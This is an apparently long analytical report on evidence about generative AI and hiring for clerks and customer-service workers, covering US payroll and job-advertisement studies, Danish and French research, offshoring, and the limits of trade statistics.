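A firm in trouble may stop hiring, and if such firms employ many young people in exposed jobs, AI will seem to have caused the drop in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore ran a regression that compares groups of workers with different exposure to AI within the same firm in the same month. This removes the influence of anything that affects all of a firm's groups equally.

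By this test, young employment fell by about 7 per cent in the most exposed fifth and about 11 per cent in the next most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed fifth. The first estimate shrinks to about 5 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, under the stricter sample rules of the 2025 version, which exclude smaller firms. A year earlier, the same rules gave a fall of nearly 12 per cent. The authors attribute the change largely to improvements in how they process the data.

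The regression is particularly weak at measuring back-office work because it relies on firms that employ people in several exposure groups. A call-centre company whose staff nearly all answer customers contributes almost nothing to the estimate, even if AI is cutting its workforce.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Firms shrink a job category by hiring fewer people or letting more go. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed at the firms in the ADP sample. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, while a gap in hiring opened between the two groups. This matches what happened at Cabot Bank, where managers cut posts by not replacing people who left.

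If firms cut hiring equally at every age, for whatever reason, the number of young workers would fall fastest. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so firms must keep hiring to maintain the group's size, while only about one in nine workers aged 41 to 49 turns 50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs by more than this can explain, and that they see a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree.

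Base salaries have barely moved, and the researchers found little difference between more and less exposed jobs, including among new hires. Base salary excludes overtime and bonuses, so the figures would not reflect lost earnings if a call centre stopped offering overtime.

They also used Anthropic's data to rank occupations by how much people use Claude to automate tasks and how much they use it to assist with them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where use was one standard deviation more automated. Assistive use had no clear effect on young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. This is the paper's best evidence that AI itself plays a part, since it is hard to see why high interest rates would spare jobs where people use AI for assistance.

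The classification is less reliable for office work, however. Supervisors of office workers are among the paper's examples of highly automated occupations in the March 2025 data, but among its examples of highly assisted ones in the later data.

### Customer service and clerical workers

The most exposed fifth includes most of the back office. Customer service representatives are its second-largest occupation, and it also includes receptionists, general office clerks, bookkeeping and billing clerks, bank tellers, secretaries, bill collectors and insurance claims clerks. But the group's results cover more than clerks, because it also includes software developers, accountants and mechanical engineers. Its largest occupation, according to the paper, is chief executives. That is implausible in a country with about 2.6 million customer service representatives, and suggests that ADP misclassifies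 some workers when it converts job titles into occupations.

The clearest result for a single back-office occupation is in customer service. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the ADP figures every month, reports "substantial employment declines" among representatives aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report falling employment among young workers in customer support and software development. Both sources show the customer service decline as a chart rather than an estimate with a margin of error, and neither compares representatives at firms that use AI with those at firms that don't.

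The best evidence on clerks is indirect and comes from two of the paper's checks. One is limited to occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees. Most large, highly exposed occupations open to people without degrees are clerical or in customer service, so this check comes close to testing the back office. Among the occupations in this check, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed.

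The other check covers only jobs that people can't easily do from home. The exposed jobs in this group include tellers, office and file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Young workers' employment again grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs. But the group also includes production supervisors and shipping clerks, so some of the gap may be unrelated to office clerks.

Declines were steeper for young women than for young men. Customer service employs more women than any other AI-exposed occupation, while men in exposed occupations more often work in technology.

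### Whether older clerks are affected

Workers over 30 show no comparable gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

This is less reassuring for clerks than for other exposed workers. In occupations with few graduates, the gap extends to workers up to age 30, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect people without degrees less well. Results for the most exposed fifth could also hide a fall among older clerks. Suppose clerks make up a quarter of the workers over 50 in that fifth, and managers and engineers make up the rest. If the number of clerks fell by 8 per cent while the number of managers and engineers grew by 8 per cent, the group would still grow by 4 per cent.

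The automation measure provides weak evidence of an effect at older ages. In the later Claude data, employment growth among workers aged 35 to 40 was 1.8 percentage points lower in occupations where use was one standard deviation more automated. Among workers over 50, the difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Older workers probably account for some of the recent fall in the number of bookkeeping clerks, half of whom are over 49. Very few are aged 22 to 25, so even a complete halt to hiring at that age could not explain most of the fall. The most likely explanation is that employers didn't replace clerks who retired, but the ADP study doesn't publish separate figures for bookkeepers by age.

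### Objections and replies

Other changes affected exposed occupations at about the same time as generative AI arrived. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths, in percentage points, before and after the researchers adjust for some of these changes. It uses firms with ADP records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Ages 22–25 | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
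| None | −17.9 | −0.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −0.9 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −2.7 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −2.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −2.9 |

None of the figures for older workers is statistically significant. For younger workers, the figure with all three adjustments is not significant, and the one for degrees is only marginally significant.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that higher rates explain the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The second point is persuasive, but the first is weaker, as they partly concede, because they measure sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, and this measure mainly reflects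 industries that produce goods. It would probably miss clerks who process mortgages. Some of those clerks may have lost their jobs because of high rates, but high rates are a poor explanation for a gap that was still growing in mid-2026.

Over-hiring in technology can't explain much of the gap. In the sample that starts in 2021, excluding technology firms reduces the gap for young workers only from 19.3 to 16.6 points. The pandemic may have affected a wider range of firms. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to less exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and was back at its old level by November 2022. If the later fall were only a correction, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 or 18 points. This is good evidence that the decline isn't only a correction, but the 2018–19 level may not be the right baseline, since exposed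 jobs might not have kept pace even without AI.

Frank and colleagues (2026) argue that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, and the ADP researchers accept that the two groups' trends differed before 2022. A table in the ADP study supports the concern. It shows how the link between AI exposure and young workers' share of new hires differs from 2019. For 2025, the difference is −1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, after allowing for remote work. For 2018, when no employer had generative AI, it is −0.6. Because the measure moved this much without AI, a movement two or three times as large can't confidently be attributed to AI.

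The evidence on remote work conflicts. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work predicted weak junior hiring better than AI did, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to ADP's records, the link with AI held up and the link with remote work largely disappeared. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and identified junior staff by role rather than by age. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and neither result settles it. For clerks, the gap among jobs that people can't do from home is some evidence that remote work is not the full explanation.

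Adjusting for education weakens the headline result most, halving the gap. The pandemic may have harmed graduates' skills, or demand for graduates may have weakened for some other reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is best at the written knowledge that colleges teach. Both readings are possible, so a range of 9 to 18 points is a fairer summary than either figure alone. This objection matters less for the back office, because the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates.

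Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results in *No Widespread Displacement* descriptive patterns, "not causal estimates of the effect of AI".

### ADP's customers and the rest of the country

The sample of ADP customers overrepresents large firms and manufacturers and includes very few firms with fewer than ten employees, where one person may do all the clerical work. Total employment in the sample grew by 6.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent in national payrolls, probably because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period.

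The American Community Survey offers a check, since it reaches far more households than the CPS. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain a little of the difference. Without the weights, the survey gap is 4.7 points.

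The two sources show similar gaps for private-sector offices in professional services, information and finance, at 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They differ most on education, health care and public administration, where ADP shows a gap of 7 points and the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing 25 points better than those in less exposed jobs. For clerks, the employer may therefore matter as much as the occupation. A young claims clerk at an insurer and a young receptionist at a clinic are in the same exposure group, but the survey suggests their prospects have moved in opposite directions. Payroll records from mostly private firms would tend to overstate the national loss.

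### Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, combined surveys of AI use with Danish records that link every worker to an employer. The surveys, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks and customer support. With these data, they could use difference-in-differences to compare workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, instead of relying on exposure scores.

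Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the latest version of their paper, that most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers said they were more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for workers or workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Employers had instead reorganised tasks, adding work such as checking AI output. Some adopters moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings. An earlier summary of the research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, adds that the result held for early-career jobs and for the heaviest users.

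This is strong evidence against large early effects. It does not rule out slow attrition, and a 2 per cent loss among America's 16 million office workers would be over 300,000 people.

The Danish researchers also found the American age pattern, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Employment of young workers had weakened in exposed occupations in Denmark. But the change at a firm was unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect firms that encouraged its use to have cut back more.

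### France

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reached a similar result with more recent data in *Generative AI*, written for the Banque de France and published in October 2026. They found that since the end of 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people most in the occupations that generative AI can most easily do or assist. Fewer contracts are ending as well. Total employment does not differ significantly between firms that report heavy use of AI and other firms, so the bank concludes that AI has so far changed hiring and departures, not the number of employees.

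French newspapers reported the findings with more alarming numbers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Both figures measure hiring, which can fall without any loss of jobs. If an insurer with 100 clerks used to replace 15 who left each year and now replaces ten who leave, its hiring has fallen by a third but it still has 100 clerks. Young people looking for a first job are worse off, but AI has displaced nobody in that office. The count of permanent hires also leaves out anyone who got a temporary contract instead.

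Loupia (2026) reported in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top a ranking of exposed jobs in France by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the central bank. Women hold nearly 63 per cent of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs, against 49.5 per cent of all jobs. The ranking measures exposure, not job losses, but firms already use AI in the exposed functions. A central bank survey by Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions.

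### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict less than their headlines do, because the researchers measured different things.

| Records | Latest data | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, United States | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, none for experienced workers |
| Denmark | About two years after ChatGPT | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
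| France | 2026 publication | Exposed occupations, and firms that use AI heavily | Fewer young permanent hires, no clear difference in total employment |

Young people in exposed jobs fall behind when researchers compare occupations, but the difference mostly disappears when they compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Something other than AI may be reducing junior office hiring everywhere, or the comparison between firms may be faulty. Staff may use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it, and growing firms tend to adopt AI sooner. Firms without AI may also hold back on hiring because they expect to buy it, or because they are losing customers to rivals that have it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise several of these problems. Even so, the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused all of the American gap is that the same age pattern appears in Denmark regardless of employers'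 AI policy.

The dates covered also matter, because the Danish estimates stop about two years after ChatGPT's release, while the American shortfall grew by four points between July 2025 and June 2026. AI systems that can finish a whole task on their own became common in offices only late in that period.

The most useful American test would compare clerks at ADP customers that use AI with clerks at those that don't. ADP removes the firms' identities, so the researchers can't add information on AI use. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest. This is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but states with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology firms, graduates and remote work.

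## What job advertisements show about hiring

The firms in ADP's payroll records employed fewer young people in exposed jobs mainly because they hired fewer of them. Firms usually advertise before they hire, so advertisements may show attrition sooner than employment counts do. For example, an insurer might employ 1,000 clerks, lose 300 of them each year and advertise every vacancy, or 25 a month. If it then advertised and filled only 250 of the 300 vacancies, the department would shrink by 5 per cent over a year. In the first month, its advertisements would fall by 17 per cent and its number of clerks by 0.4 per cent.

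Advertisements can also fall because fewer people leave their jobs, even if no jobs disappear. Departures slowed after 2022 at the firms ADP covers. Hiring was also weak generally. Lodefalk (2026) cites a chart in which US job openings fell by more than 30 per cent after November 2022. Researchers therefore compare advertisements across firms or occupations instead of relying on the total.

### Turning advertisements into data

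Most American studies use data from Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from job boards and employers' career pages and removes duplicates. Each record includes the employer, the location, the date the advertisement first appeared and its full text. Lightcast also assigns an occupation code and estimates the probability that the job is junior or senior. Researchers can then count an advertisement with a 70 per cent chance of being junior as 0.7 of a junior advertisement.

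Recruitment agencies complicate the counts because their advertisements often don't identify the employer. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) leaves out staffing companies' advertisements for this or a similar reason. This makes firms easier to compare, but it removes from the data the temporary clerical jobs that agencies fill, which employers may cut first.

### Share prices and AI agents

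In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task and use other software. Few firms publish how much they use agents, so the researchers inferred each firm's exposure from its share price.

1. They took data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models, covering about two quadrillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They counted a response as agentic if it ended by calling an outside tool, such as a database, and calculated how fast this use grew each week.
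2. For each listed firm, they estimated how its weekly share returns moved with that growth over 26 weeks, after allowing for the whole market. The result is the firm's "agentic beta". It is high if the shares tended to beat expectations in weeks when agent use grew quickly.
3. They matched 34.8 million US advertisements, from January 2022 to July 2026, to 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries.
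4. They compared each firm's average monthly advertisements over the following months with its average over the previous three. They allowed for the month, the industry and nine characteristics of the firm, including size and profitability.

Job advertisements at firms whose agentic AI beta was one standard deviation higher grew by 2.11 per cent less over six months and by 3.20 per cent less over nine. A similar measure based on general AI use had no significant effect once the researchers included the agentic measure.

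A company's shares might move because investors already expect it to hire less. To reduce this problem, Borri and colleagues also ran an event study, which follows firms before and after a particular date, in this case 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. They fixed each firm's beta three days earlier. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5 per cent that month to 76.8 per cent a year later.

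In the six months after the release, advertisements grew 4.73 per cent less at firms with a beta one standard deviation higher. Firms with higher and lower betas had shown no detectable difference in any month from January 2024 until the release. If a firm normally replaces 30 per cent of its staff each year and hires in proportion to its advertisements, a 4.73 per cent cut in advertisements would lower its employment by only about 0.7 per cent in six months.

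The fall was concentrated in less senior jobs. With general AI exposure held constant, growth in advertisements for non-senior jobs was 4.54 per cent lower over six months. The estimate for senior jobs was 0.39 per cent lower, which was indistinguishable from zero. Advertisements asking for up to five years' experience grew by 4.87 per cent less, while those asking for six or more showed no significant change. Advertised pay did not fall.

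The researchers also give separate estimates for five broad groups of occupations. The table shows how much six-month advertisement growth differs when beta is one standard deviation higher, first across the whole period and then after the Claude Code release.

| Occupations | Whole period | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Management, business, science and arts | −1.15% | −2.27% |
| Sales and office | −1.62% | −2.67% |
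| Production, transport and moving goods | −0.69% | −2.80% |
| Service | −0.79% | −1.75% |
| Natural resources, construction and maintenance | −0.59% | −0.14% |

Sales and office jobs fell the most over the whole period. After the release, however, production and transport jobs fell slightly more, although coding agents cannot do physical work such as loading lorries. This suggests that high-beta firms were cutting back at least partly for reasons other than substitution. The sales and office figure combines clerks with shop assistants, and consumer goods and retail companies placed about 41 per cent of the advertisements. There is no separate figure for clerks or customer service.

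All five estimates are smaller than the 4.73 per cent for all advertisements, probably because the growth formula adds one to each count, which reduces the measured change at firms with few advertisements in a group. The true fall in office advertisements may therefore be larger than 2.67 per cent.

### How the share-price measure could fail

The method assumes that investors can tell which firms AI agents will affect, and that OpenRouter's customers resemble other users. Both assumptions are doubtful for the back office. OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's tokens. In a sample of its requests from June to October 2026, coding accounted for 33 per cent of tokens and customer support for 1.3 per cent. Weekly growth in OpenRouter use may therefore reveal little about payroll departments.

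The method can also misclassify firms that investors expect to lose customers to AI agents. If a listed call-centre contractor's shares fall whenever AI agent use surges, its beta is low, and the method counts it among the least exposed firms even though its staff may be the first to lose work. Job cuts at such companies would make the estimated effect smaller than the real one.

Each beta is also estimated from at most 26 weekly observations. The window before the release includes May and June 2025, when OpenRouter's monthly agentic tokens fell by nearly half. A share that happened to move with that swing would get a misleading score. However, the researchers limited the influence of extreme weeks and got similar results with windows of 20 to 34 weeks.

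Borri and colleagues found that firms with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in official filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5 per cent. That is good evidence that the betas contain some information about agents. But the relation between betas and job advertisements was strongest in health companies and close to zero in high technology and telecommunications, where one would expect agents to matter most.

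The event study also depends on the assumption that advertisements at high-beta and low-beta firms would have moved in parallel without the release. Similar trends beforehand make this more plausible, but they can't rule out some other change that affected high-beta firms from October 2025.

### Firms that advertise for AI staff

Advertisements can also show which firms are adopting AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for firms recruiting people to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They searched 198.8 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to pick out the genuine vacancies for such work, finding 131,845 from 10,433 firms. These adopters were under 4 per cent of the firms in the sample but had 16 per cent of its jobs.

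The researchers then used LinkedIn profiles to follow employment at these firms and about 270,000 others. Junior employment moved in parallel at the two groups until the end of 2022, then fell about 9 per cent at adopters relative to the rest within six quarters. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. When they instead measured time from each firm's first AI vacancy, junior employment began to fall after about two quarters and was 8 per cent lower after eight.

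Junior employment fell because hiring slowed. After the start of 2023, adopters hired about four fewer junior workers a quarter relative to other firms, and about one fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this an 80 per cent reduction in hiring, but they divide by an average of 5.06 junior hires that seems to cover all firms, most of them much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the reduction was probably closer to 25 per cent.

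Job advertisements also fell at adopters from early 2023, which suggests that adopters wanted fewer workers and weren't just struggling to find them. But the advertisement data in this study have no seniority labels, so they can't show whether the decline was in junior jobs.

Substitution alone can't easily explain the early start, because few firms could have automated much within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over, since not hiring is cheaper than dismissing people later. In that case, some of the fall could reverse if those expectations prove wrong. They found no sign that adopters had been unusually sensitive to earlier interest rate shocks, and controlling for industry differences barely changed the result.

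The study is less informative about clerks. LinkedIn overrepresents managers and professionals, and more than half the adopters are in information or professional services. A wholesaler that buys invoice software without advertising for an AI engineer would count as a non-adopter. Including such firms in the comparison group would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

### Clerical advertisements

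The largest estimated fall in job advertisements for office work comes from the World Bank. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu compared US advertisements for the half of occupations that AI could more easily replace with those for the other half, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that advertisements for the more replaceable half fell by 12 per cent on average relative to the rest. The gap grew from 6 per cent in the first year to 18 per cent by the third, and the fall in administrative support was 40 per cent.

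A 40 per cent fall in advertisements can't mean a 40 per cent fall in jobs, and it probably overstates the fall in hiring too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 1.7 million office and administrative openings each year. If employers stopped filling 40 per cent of them and people kept leaving at the expected rate, these occupations would lose about 680,000 jobs a year. The household survey recorded a fall of about 300,000 people in the latest year, so departures may have slowed, or employers may have cut advertising more than hiring.

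Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubt that AI is the main cause of the fall in job advertisements for AI-exposed occupations relative to others. Their Liberty Street Economics article, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), compares occupations from 2018 to 2025 using Lightcast data and Anthropic's observed exposure scores. The decline began before ChatGPT, did not clearly speed up afterwards and levelled off after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles moved broadly together.

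This conflicts with the widening gap the World Bank found, perhaps because the two teams rank occupations differently. If the New York economists have the dates right, a comparison that starts with ChatGPT's release would attribute to AI a decline that had already begun. The 40 per cent figure is particularly open to this objection, since clerical employment was shrinking long before 2022. The New York results cast less doubt on the effect Borri and colleagues found, which appears after September 2025 and depends on the firm rather than the occupation's exposure score.

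Counting advertisements also misses changes in their content. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes shifts in hiring between more and less exposed jobs from changes in duties within jobs. For mid-level jobs, the two contributed almost equally to the change in the exposure of advertised work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI could do became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, though the evidence was only marginally significant. A firm might therefore place as many advertisements for billing clerks as before but stop asking for data entry.

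### Hires without advertisements and advertisements without hires

One advertisement can lead to no hires or to many. A call centre with high turnover might keep a single advertisement open all year and halve its intake without changing the advertisement count. Other employers advertise jobs they never fill. Research on a Chinese recruitment site, summarised in Gan's *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), found that, after ChatGPT's release, exposed occupations attracted more applications but fewer positive replies from employers, a change that advertisement counts alone would miss.

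Small offices are largely absent from these studies because they often hire through acquaintances and researchers leave out firms with few vacancies. Borri and colleagues included only companies that averaged at least eight advertisements a month in 2024, to focus on those that Lightcast covers well. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as active only if it had at least 20 new positions in just over four years. The wholesaler, whose three missing advertisements were spread over two years, would probably not qualify for either sample.

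The listed companies that Borri and colleagues studied placed only 18 per cent of the advertisements in Lightcast's data, averaging 334 a month each. The study therefore leaves out most hospitals, schools and government offices, which employ many clerks. Like Hampole and colleagues' study, it compares firms with one another, so it can't give a national total.

### AI or work moved abroad

An insurer that moves its claims processing to Manila stops advertising for claims clerks in Ohio, just as it would if it had automated the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention offshoring as another possible explanation for weak graduate hiring, but their main checks are for interest rates, the technology boom and the supply of workers.

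Borri and colleagues found that growth in advertisements was 1.75 per cent lower for remote or hybrid jobs and 4.50 per cent lower for on-site ones, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. If offshoring were the main cause, advertisements for jobs that people can do remotely should have fallen most. The result is weak evidence against offshoring, since an employer can require a clerk to come to the office and later send the same work abroad.

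Remote work makes it harder to isolate AI's effect on hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations more suited to remote work also tended to be more exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77). Considered separately, being two standard deviations higher on either measure predicted a fall of about three percentage points in the share of an occupation's advertisements open to people with little experience. When both measures were considered together, only remote work remained a reliable predictor.

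Lambert and Schindler attribute the remote-work effect to juniors being harder to supervise and train at a distance. But employers that learned to manage clerks working from home could also hire clerks abroad, so the effect may include some offshoring. A newsletter post, Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks, which prepared them for automation. On this view, remote work and AI are successive steps in the same change. Similarly, scanned cheques at Cabot Bank could go either to software or to a distant keying centre.

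A better test would match an employer's advertisements at home with its advertisements for the same work abroad. Lightcast's data could support part of this, since the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* draws on a Lightcast database of 28 million listings. But the test would find only firms that open their own foreign offices. If an insurer hires a supplier in Manila, any new advertisement carries the supplier's name.

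## Office work bought from contractors, foreign suppliers and software firms

When an insurer hands its claims processing to a supplier in Manila, the clerks leave its payroll and a cost that used to be wages becomes a purchase. The same happens if it hires a payroll bureau in Ohio or subscribes to an AI service. In *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs*, a paper for the OECD, Broecke (2024) sorts such decisions by who does the work and where. The Manila contract is both outsourcing and offshoring because the work goes to another firm in another country, while an AI service may involve no worker in any location.

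Trade statistics and national accounts record purchases of office work. These records don't depend on employers explaining why they cut jobs, so after 2000 economists hoped to use them to measure how much office work had moved abroad.

### Which data pick up which kind of offshoring

In 2004 GAO listed six activities that people called offshoring, along with the official data that should capture each one. Most people would use the word for the first two.

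| What the organisation does | Services imports | US employment | Data on foreign investment and multinationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys payroll and call-centre work from a foreign company instead of doing it in-house | Payment | Jobs lost | Nothing |
| Moves the same work to its own new branch abroad | Payment to the branch | Jobs lost | The investment, and the branch's staff and sales |
| Opens a branch abroad and keeps its US operations as they were | No change | No change | The investment, and the branch's staff and sales |
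| Moves production for US and foreign customers abroad | Higher imports (and lower exports) | Jobs lost | The investment, and the branch's staff and sales |
| Divides its work among branches in several countries | Payments by the US operations, but not those between foreign branches | Jobs lost and jobs gained | The investment, and the branches' staff and sales |
| A state agency hires a foreign company to write software | Payment | Jobs lost, if the agency cut posts | Nothing (state purchasing records might help) |

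"Jobs lost" in the table means only that the employment count falls; the data don't link the fall to the payment. For the third row, GAO noted that the data also miss any jobs the company would have created at home if it had expanded there instead.

A similar table for AI has more gaps.

| What the firm does | Purchases | US employment | What nobody records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys an AI service and doesn't replace clerks who leave | Payment to a software firm | Fewer clerks | That the two are connected |
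| Builds its own tool on a general AI model | A small computing bill, mixed with other uses | Fewer clerks | What the computing was for |
| Handles more invoices with AI and the same clerks | Payment to a software firm | No change | Jobs it would have created |
| Drops a US payroll bureau and uses AI instead | Lower sales at the bureau | Fewer clerks at the bureau | Why the bureau lost the customer |
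| Drops a foreign supplier and uses AI instead | Lower services imports | No change | Jobs lost abroad |
| Keeps a foreign supplier that starts to use AI | Imports unchanged, or lower if the supplier cuts its price | No change | Jobs lost abroad |

Trade statisticians had categories for bookkeeping and data processing bought from abroad, but a single monthly subscription to a general AI model may cover work on invoices, marketing copy and software.

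### Imports without a count of jobs

GAO linked offshoring to trade in business, professional and technical services. US imports of these services rose from $21.2 billion in 1997 to $37.5 billion in 2002, an increase of 77 per cent. Exports rose by 49 per cent and exceeded imports. GAO's *Offshoring of Services* (2005) put imports at $40.7 billion in 2004.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles these figures, asks firms what they buy abroad but not who did the work before. The category also mixes bookkeeping with legal advice, engineering and research. The increase of $16.3 billion up to 2002 is therefore compatible with very different job losses. If all of it replaced American employees, the loss would be 326,000 jobs at $50,000 of imports per job, or 815,000 if foreign suppliers did the same job for $20,000. If American staff had never done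 any of the work, the loss would be zero.

They also showed little about where the work went. About 71 per cent of the imports in 2002 were payments between parts of the same company, and BEA did not break these down by country and type of service. Canada and Britain supplied 44 per cent of the rest, and India ranked eighth. Imports of computer and data processing services from India rose from $8 million in 1997 to $133 million in 2000, then fell to $76 million in 2002. The rise was probably due in part to American firms hiring Indian programmers to prepare their systems for the year 2000.

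### One trade, two very different totals

In October 2005 GAO reported that Indian sources put India's 2003 exports of these services to the United States at $8.7 billion, about 21 times the $420 million in imports shown in American statistics. GAO found five reasons for the gap.

| Reason | Size |
|---|---|
| India counts work by Indians living in the United States as exports. American statistics exclude residents, which includes anyone who stays a year or more | 40–50% of India's figure, according to Indian officials |
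| India counts packaged software and software installed on computers, which the United States treats as goods. It also counts some financial services that the United States puts in another category | 10–15% of India's figure for the software |
| India counts sales to American-owned offices outside the United States | Not measured |
| American figures for individual countries leave out trade within a company | Not measured, but such trade was 73% of these imports from all countries |
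| BEA's surveys miss some importers | Unknown |

BEA replied that the gap mostly or entirely disappears once both countries use the same definitions. For 2002, its figures showed $288 million of imports from India between unrelated companies. Worldwide, imports within companies were 2.51 times as large as imports between unrelated ones, so BEA added $722 million, for a total of $1.01 billion. It then cut India's figure of $6.46 billion by 70 to 95 per cent, which left a range of $323 million to $1.94 billion that includes the American total.

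This is less convincing than it looks, because the upper end of the range is six times the lower end. Part of the cut is also a guess, since nobody had measured India's sales to American-owned offices abroad. BEA assumed that they were 20 to 30 per cent of the total because an Indian official had called them "likely a significant factor". In a narrower comparison, BEA used a survey by India's central bank to estimate Indian exports of computer services to the United States at about $1.29 billion. Its own estimate of the same trade was $572 million. Differences in definition probably explain most of the original gap, but the United States may still have missed about half of the trade in computer services.

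GAO tested the surveys by giving BEA the names of 104 companies that, according to public sources, probably bought services from India. BEA had 87 of them on at least one mailing list and had sent 54 the survey that GAO thought appropriate. Of these, 51 replied and 15 reported imports from India. Some of the others may have bought too little to have to report it by country, and GAO's list was not a random sample, so the test shows that the surveys had gaps but not how large they were. BEA added 13 of the 17 companies missing from its mailing lists.

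Sellers were much easier to count than buyers. Indian software exporters had to report their sales to a government programme to receive tax benefits, and about 900 firms belonged to the trade association that collected the figures. The American buyers numbered in the thousands and were spread across every industry. AI services are similar, with a few large sellers and many customers, so surveying the sellers would probably measure spending better than surveying the customers. But it would have the same weakness as the Indian figures, because a seller knows what it sold but not whose job, if anyone's, the purchase replaced.

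### The saving that price indexes miss

Even an accurate dollar total understates how much work a country buys abroad if the foreign work is cheaper. Statisticians convert spending into quantities by dividing it by a price index, and Houseman (2008) argued in *Outsourcing and Offshoring* that these indexes miss the price cut that makes firms switch to foreign suppliers.

To be sure of comparing like with like, the Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the price of one product from one seller or importer over time. Houseman, Kurz and colleagues (2010), in *Offshoring and the State of American Manufacturing*, illustrate the result with an imaginary chemical that costs $10 an ounce from an American supplier and $6 from a Chinese one. If buyers move 30 per cent of their purchases to the Chinese supplier, the average price they pay falls from $10 to $8.80, or by 12 per cent. The official index doesn't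 change, because each supplier still charges what it charged before. The size of the error is

(1 + *i*) × *s* × *d*

where *i* is the inflation rate in the index, *s* is the share of purchases that moves to the cheaper supplier, and *d* is the discount. Here it is 1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Since the index is too high, the quantity of imported parts comes out too low, and manufacturers appear to make the same goods from fewer inputs. Houseman and colleagues estimated that this overstated yearly productivity growth in US manufacturing by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points between 1997 and 2007, and growth in value added (output minus purchased inputs) by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Outside the computer industry, the error may account for a fifth to a half of the growth in value added. The range is wide because nobody records the discounts systematically, so the researchers inferred them from import prices,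 case studies and press reports. The estimates cover materials, not office services.

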